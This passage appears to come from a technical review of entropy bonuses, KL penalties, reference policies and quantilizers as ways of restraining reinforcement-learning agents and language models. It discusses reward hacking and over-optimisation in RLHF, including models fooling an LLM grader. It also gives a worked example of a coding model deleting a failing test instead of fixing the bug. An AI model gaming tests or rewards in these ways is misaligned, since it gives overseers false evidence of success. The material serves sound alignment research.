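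Such a feedback loop would make entropy run away instead of settling at a slightly higher level, and several training runs fit this pattern. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no runaway at a weight of 0.001. At 0.005, the model's probabilities were nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary by step 40, and it wrote mostly meaningless text. *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports an even narrower margin. A weight of 0.001 only delayed the fall in entropy, 0.003 made entropy explode, and both lowered the test score. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from such training, no constant weight is stable because the pressure towards low entropy changes over time. A weight that works at step 50 may be too weak by step 200 or too strong by step 400.

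The ordinary entropy bonus makes little difference when its weight is well chosen. The table compares it with versions that count entropy only among the more likely tokens. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and rows that cover several benchmarks are simple averages.

| Experiment | No bonus | All tokens | Likely tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B model, mathematics | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
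| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B model, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B model, mathematics | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B model, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 7B model, five benchmarks | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Shen, 1.5B mathematics model, six benchmarks | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, 1.5B reasoning model, six benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |

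The last two rows come from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025). Across all seven rows, the bonus over all tokens changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction, while the restricted versions raised it by 0.8 to 2.9 points. On a preference-training task where the bonus also replaced a reference model, Huang and colleagues found that the bonus over all tokens slightly lowered the reward at both model sizes.

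These results suggest that randomness among plausible tokens is useful, while a pull towards the whole vocabulary is mostly not. Huang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because their method changes only which tokens count and how it scales their entropy. Jiang and colleagues also apply the bonus only at the most uncertain positions and hold entropy near its starting level, and Shen adjusts the weight during training, so some of their gains may come from those changes. The ordinary bonus's one advantage in Shen's experiments was speed, as the mathematics model reached the best score of the version without a bonus in 49 GPU-hours instead of 57.

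Shen also ran an artificial test with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. The value-gap formula alone doesn't predict such a sharp change, because going from 15 acceptable actions to one raises the required gap by only 2.7α. With so few good actions, the agent may also have trouble finding them, and spreading probability over all 100,000 does little to help.

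An alternative is to seek variety between whole solutions rather than between tokens. The method in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* adds a random number to half of the training prompts and rewards the model for writing confidently after seeing the number. It keeps a weaker entropy bonus for the other prompts. Across four models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.2 to 4.0 points higher than with the same training without an entropy term.

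## How to choose a reference policy when restraint is the aim

A KL penalty can restrain an agent only if the reference policy itself behaves acceptably. The entropy bonus harms long reasoning so much because a uniform reference treats every token in the vocabulary as an equally good default. The table compares five candidate reference policies, assuming a KL penalty and a reference that stays fixed during training.

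| Reference | Behaviour at zero reward | Effect of relabelling or re-measuring actions | What the designer must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Acts at random | Changes the reference | The list or range of actions | Harmful actions get the same weight as harmless ones |
| Passive dynamics | Lets the system run uncontrolled | None if the dynamics are measured; a random walk depends on the listed moves | How the system moves without control | The uncontrolled system may be dangerous |
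| Softened do-nothing | Mostly does nothing, sometimes intervenes at random | Changes how interventions share their probability | Which action does nothing, and how often to allow others | Inaction may be harmful, and useful interventions cost as much as damaging ones |
| Learned across tasks | Repeats habits common to the training tasks | None if the designer converts the reference too | A set of tasks, and what to hide from the reference | Bad habits common to all tasks cost nothing |
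| Model of human behaviour | Acts like the people in the data | None if the designer converts the reference too | Demonstrations or text of good quality | It copies mistakes and is unreliable in unfamiliar situations |

A trained reference policy assigns probabilities to behaviour that occurred, so a designer can convert them to a new list of actions or a new coordinate without changing the KL penalty.

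### References learned across tasks

A walking robot needs a similar gait wherever it is going. Galashov and colleagues use such shared behaviour as a reference by training a second network to predict the agent's actions from only part of the agent's input, typically leaving out the goal. Because the second network can't tell the tasks apart, its best prediction is the agent's average behaviour across them.

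Suppose a maintenance controller serves two equally common kinds of customer, and the reference policy doesn't depend on the kind. The controller waits with probability 0.9 for one kind and repairs with probability 0.9 for the other. The reference that minimizes the average penalty gives each action a probability of 0.5, which leaves an average penalty of 0.368 nats for treating the two kinds differently. If the controller treats all customers the same, the learned reference matches its policy and the penalty is zero, whether the controller waits with probability 0.9 or makes needless repairs.

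Galashov and colleagues note that their objective favours no particular behaviour in advance. This suits their aim of faster learning, but a reference that trains alongside the agent can't discourage a bad habit the agent shows in every task. With no task reward, any policy that ignores the information hidden from the reference is optimal, because the reference can learn to match it. A designer who wants restraint therefore has to train the reference on behaviour already known to be acceptable and then freeze it.

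Even a good reference policy can be a poor guide when circumstances change. In one experiment, a four-legged walker stayed close to its reference between targets but departed sharply from it near each target, where it had to stop and turn. If a warning light were hidden from the reference, an agent that stopped for the light would incur the same kind of penalty for departing from the reference.

Galashov and colleagues compared learned references with an ordinary entropy bonus on three simulated bodies: a jumping ball, a four-legged walker and a humanoid with 21 actuators. When the agent earned reward only for reaching a goal, the learned reference considerably sped up learning for the walker and the humanoid. It made little or no difference for the ball, or on tasks that gave frequent reward.

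They also trained agents on 30 first-person tasks, many of them in mazes, with 648 possible actions. Most researchers use a short, hand-picked action list for these tasks, with more ways of moving forward than backward. On the full list, a uniform reference performed worse than every learned one, including a single fixed distribution that ignored the agent's situation. That distribution assigned about 70% probability to moving forward and about 10% to moving backward. On the hand-picked list, learned references brought no gain, presumably because the list already favored moving forward.

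*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) examines what different references learn. In its main task, an ant-like robot has to push a box to one target and then walk to another. It earns a reward of 10 for each part and 50 more for completing both. Most agents learned to walk to the target but never discovered the reward for moving the box.

Tirumala and colleagues varied what the reference policy could observe, then let it act alone, which is equivalent to testing the agent with zero reward. A reference that observed only the robot's joints wandered about, while one that also observed the targets walked towards them. One that observed the joints and the box pushed the box around, and the agent trained with it learned fastest. They point out that the best choice would change if touching the box carried a penalty. An agent tied to the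 box-pushing reference would push boxes even without being asked to.

The mathematical form of the reference can introduce behaviour that no task contained. Suppose the right action is −1 when a light is off and +1 when it is on, the two cases are equally common, and the reference doesn't receive the light's state as input. A single Gaussian fitted to these actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so it makes 0, which is never correct, about 1.65 times as likely as either correct action. Tirumala and colleagues address this with references that can represent several distinct behaviours.

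### References learned from a planner

More recent methods learn the reference from a planner. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, the planner samples many action sequences, simulates them in a learned model of the environment, and shifts its search towards the sequences with the highest predicted reward. One network learns to imitate the planner and serves as the reference. A second network, the policy, proposes sequences to the planner and is trained with a KL penalty for departing from the reference. The reference network averages over stored planning results, many from older versions of the planner.

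On 14 tasks with a simulated humanoid that has 61 action dimensions, the paper reports the average of the middle half of the results. An existing method with an entropy term and no KL penalty scored 255, and one that only imitates the planner scored 590. The new method scored 723 when reward and the KL penalty had equal weight, and 744 when the penalty had nine times the weight of the reward. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but in one balancing task the scores were 690 against 66 and 87. On seven tasks with fewer action dimensions, the methods that used the planner as a reference scored between 936 and 940, and the method that didn't scored 886.

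Using a planner as the reference policy is a good way to improve performance, but it restrains an agent poorly. The planner searches for the highest predicted reward, so it is likely to exploit any error in the reward, and the penalty then pulls the policy towards the same exploit.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent with a provable limit on how much it can amplify harmful behaviour in its reference. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and is indifferent to whether it causes a crash.

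Carey (2019) describes quantilization in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which serves as the reference policy, and ranks the actions by their stated reward. It keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-ranked action that has nonzero base probability.

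Rescaling the top fraction q multiplies each action's base probability by at most 1/q. If catastrophic actions have a total base probability of c, the quantilizer therefore takes one with probability at most c/q.

Suppose q is 0.01 and 5% of the available actions are catastrophic. A uniform base bounds the probability of a catastrophic action at 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. A base that takes catastrophic actions only 0.001% of the time gives a bound of 0.1%. The uniform base can also remove the restraint. With ten actions and q = 0.1, a quantilizer with a uniform base always takes the top-ranked action, as a maximiser would.

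Showing that a reference policy is safe enough takes a lot of evidence. A designer needs about 300,000 independent samples with no catastrophe to be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below 0.001%. The designer must also be able to recognise a catastrophe, and the samples must come from situations like those the agent will face.

The same argument bounds harm that the stated reward leaves out. If this harm averages k under the base, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Carey shows that this bound can fail when the stated reward also leaves out benefits. The base can then look harmless on average because hidden benefits offset hidden harm, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only copying the base has a guarantee.

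The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a harmful sequence can become about a million times as likely as under the base policy. Carey avoids this by ranking whole episodes.

A KL penalty doesn't give the same protection as quantilization. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base. But another policy with the same divergence could take catastrophic actions 46% of the time even though the base takes them 0.001% of the time. KL divergence averages the log probability ratio over actions, so a policy can make one very unlikely kind of action far more likely and still have a moderate divergence.

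### Human demonstrations as the base

Carey tested quantilizers with human demonstrations as the base and a flawed reward in each of three tasks. A car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. A pinball player earned the game's score, which it could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Collecting the demonstrations took fairly little time, around four hours for the robot's 3,835.

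Agents that maximised the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. But the quantilizers were substantially better than plain imitation only in the robot task, and only at q = 0.01. They were somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Most of the protection therefore came from the human base distribution rather than from selecting the highest-scoring demonstrations.

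The results also didn't follow the theory closely. Quantilization worked best for the robot, but the theory offers a guarantee only for pinball, where the hidden part of the reward can never be positive. One likely reason is that Carey approximated quantilizers with networks that imitated the top-ranked demonstrations, and imitation introduces errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Entropy bonuses in preference training

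Language models contain a model of human behaviour because they learn to predict text that people wrote. Training from human preferences uses a language model as the reference policy. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then raises the predicted score, with a KL penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model can mistakenly give high scores to responses unlike any that people compared. Exploiting these errors until quality falls is called over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

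Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced this KL penalty with an entropy bonus in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise online posts. They then used another language model as a judge to measure how often the models' summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

| Model | Training | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
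| 1B | Starting model | None | Won 30–35% |
| 1B | Well-tuned KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Won 50–55% |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimised at every weight |
| 1B | No regulariser | 10⁻⁷ | Won about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong results |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Never beat the starting model |

At the lower learning rate, the smaller model also did reasonably well with an entropy bonus. But it did about as well with no regulariser, so the good result came from the slower training. The entropy bonus fell and then stabilised in the successful runs, but rose in the over-optimised ones. This suggests that rewarding entropy can make reward hacking worse.

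An entropy bonus offers no protection against errors in the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when two outputs have the same probability under the reference, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on the reward. With a uniform reference, this is true of every pair of outputs. Suppose the starting model makes a fluent summary e⁴⁰ times as likely as a garbled one. Under a KL penalty to that model with a weight of 0.05, the garbled summary must receive 2 more units of reward than the fluent one to become equally likely. Under an entropy bonus, it becomes the more likely of the two if its reward is mistakenly even slightly higher.

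Çağatan and Akgün also tracked how far each model moved from its starting point. The divergence soon grew only very slowly with a well-tuned KL penalty, but kept growing almost linearly with an entropy bonus. The two entropy-trained models ended at nearly the same divergence, but only the larger one collapsed, so the same number of nats isn't equally safe for different models. Much stricter limits on the size of each update didn't prevent the larger model from collapsing.

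Small changes in the KL penalty's weight could lead to over-optimisation, and the right weight differed between models trained on the same data. The comparison with the entropy bonus is also imperfect, because the bonus was divided by response length and the KL penalty was not. The experiments covered only two small models and one dataset. Rewarding low entropy, the opposite of the usual bonus, worked for the smaller model at the higher learning rate but was unstable for the larger one.

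### Why SimPO fares better

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) has no reference model either, but it performs well. It works offline, learning from a fixed set of compared responses instead of generating new ones during training.

Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from the entropy objective. At its optimum, the difference in reward between two responses is α times the difference in their log probabilities. Substituting this into the standard formula for how people choose between two options gives a training loss that needs no separate reward model. SimPO also divides α by the length of the response and requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a set margin.

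Çağatan and Akgün suggest two reasons why the offline version fares better. The fixed dataset limits training to responses that people compared, so the model has less opportunity to find strange ones that a reward model would overrate. The margin may also partly substitute for a reference model. In Direct Preference Optimization, a related method that uses a reference model, the reference contributes a separate amount to each comparison. When they measured these amounts for the smaller Pythia model, the values fell within a fairly narrow range, which a constant margin can approximate.

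This protection is limited. On the summarisation task, SimPO over-optimised at every margin when the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and larger margins made this worse. It performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. SimPO therefore still depends on a low learning rate and a dataset of reasonable responses, even though its formula has no reference policy.

### Doubts about the KL penalty in current training

Researchers today disagree about how much a KL penalty to a trusted model contributes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recent work that drops the penalty for being too conservative for long reasoning, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero. But RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that the training program open-instruct still uses a fixed weight of 0.05.

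The source of the reward explains part of the disagreement. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. Such a rule usually stays accurate however far the model moves from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is riskier when a learned reward model or another language model gives the score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise describes the penalty as significantly reducing reward hacking, while somewhat limiting what the model can learn.

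If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, even a very small penalty for departing from the reference has an effect, because the correct answers have equal reward and the reference determines their relative probabilities. This preserves the starting model's variety but places almost no limit on how unusual a rewarded response can be.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks where the reward is wrong, so they propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on steep changes in reward. Their method beat the KL penalty in several experiments and stopped a small model from fooling a language model that graded its mathematics. Their theory covers Gaussian policies over continuous actions, which language models don't use, and it doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is also wrong.

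A model that stays close to its starting model after training with a KL penalty might have stayed fairly close without the penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards those with low KL divergence from the starting model.

The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* asks whether methods that limit changes in action probabilities explain why language models find bizarre solutions less often than the game-playing agents of the 2010s did. One reply doubts that the KL penalty does much to restrain long-term plans. It argues that the penalty keeps sentences natural, but that natural sentences can still lead to blatant reward hacking.

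The penalty for departing from the reference policy depends on how unlikely the text is under that policy, and a harmful plan may need only one unlikely decision. Suppose a programming model must choose between fixing a bug and deleting the test that detects it, and the reference policy deletes the test 1% of the time. Choosing deletion incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.23 at a weight of 0.05. If passing the test is worth 1, the penalty won't prevent the deletion. By contrast, 1,000 tokens of gibberish at 5 nats each would reduce the reward by 250.

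### The case for a uniform reference

A uniform reference needs no demonstrations, training tasks or model of the system. A designer can also calculate the exact probability it gives each action, whereas a neural network may give unexpected probabilities in situations missing from its training data.

A uniform reference also avoids building in anyone's bad habits. Suppose technicians overhaul a machine in 60% of periods, mostly out of routine, and leave it alone in the other 40%. If the reference matches their behaviour, the penalty is 0.51 nats for always overhauling and 0.92 nats for always waiting, which favours the wasteful routine. With a uniform reference over ten available actions, the penalty is 2.30 nats for either, so the choice between them depends on the task reward.

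The same neutrality helps an agent find solutions that people haven't tried. If a model of human behavior gives a useful action a probability of one in a billion, taking that action with certainty incurs a KL penalty of 20.7 nats, nine times the penalty under a uniform reference with ten actions. The results of Galashov and colleagues also suggest that a learned reference adds little when the action list is short and well chosen or the reward is frequent.

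These advantages are greatest in a simulator, where a random action can't hurt anyone. A designer can explore there with a uniform reference, then train the final policy against a reference that behaves acceptably. The second stage has to be long enough to remove any exploits the agent learned in the first, because changing the reference doesn't by itself change the policy.
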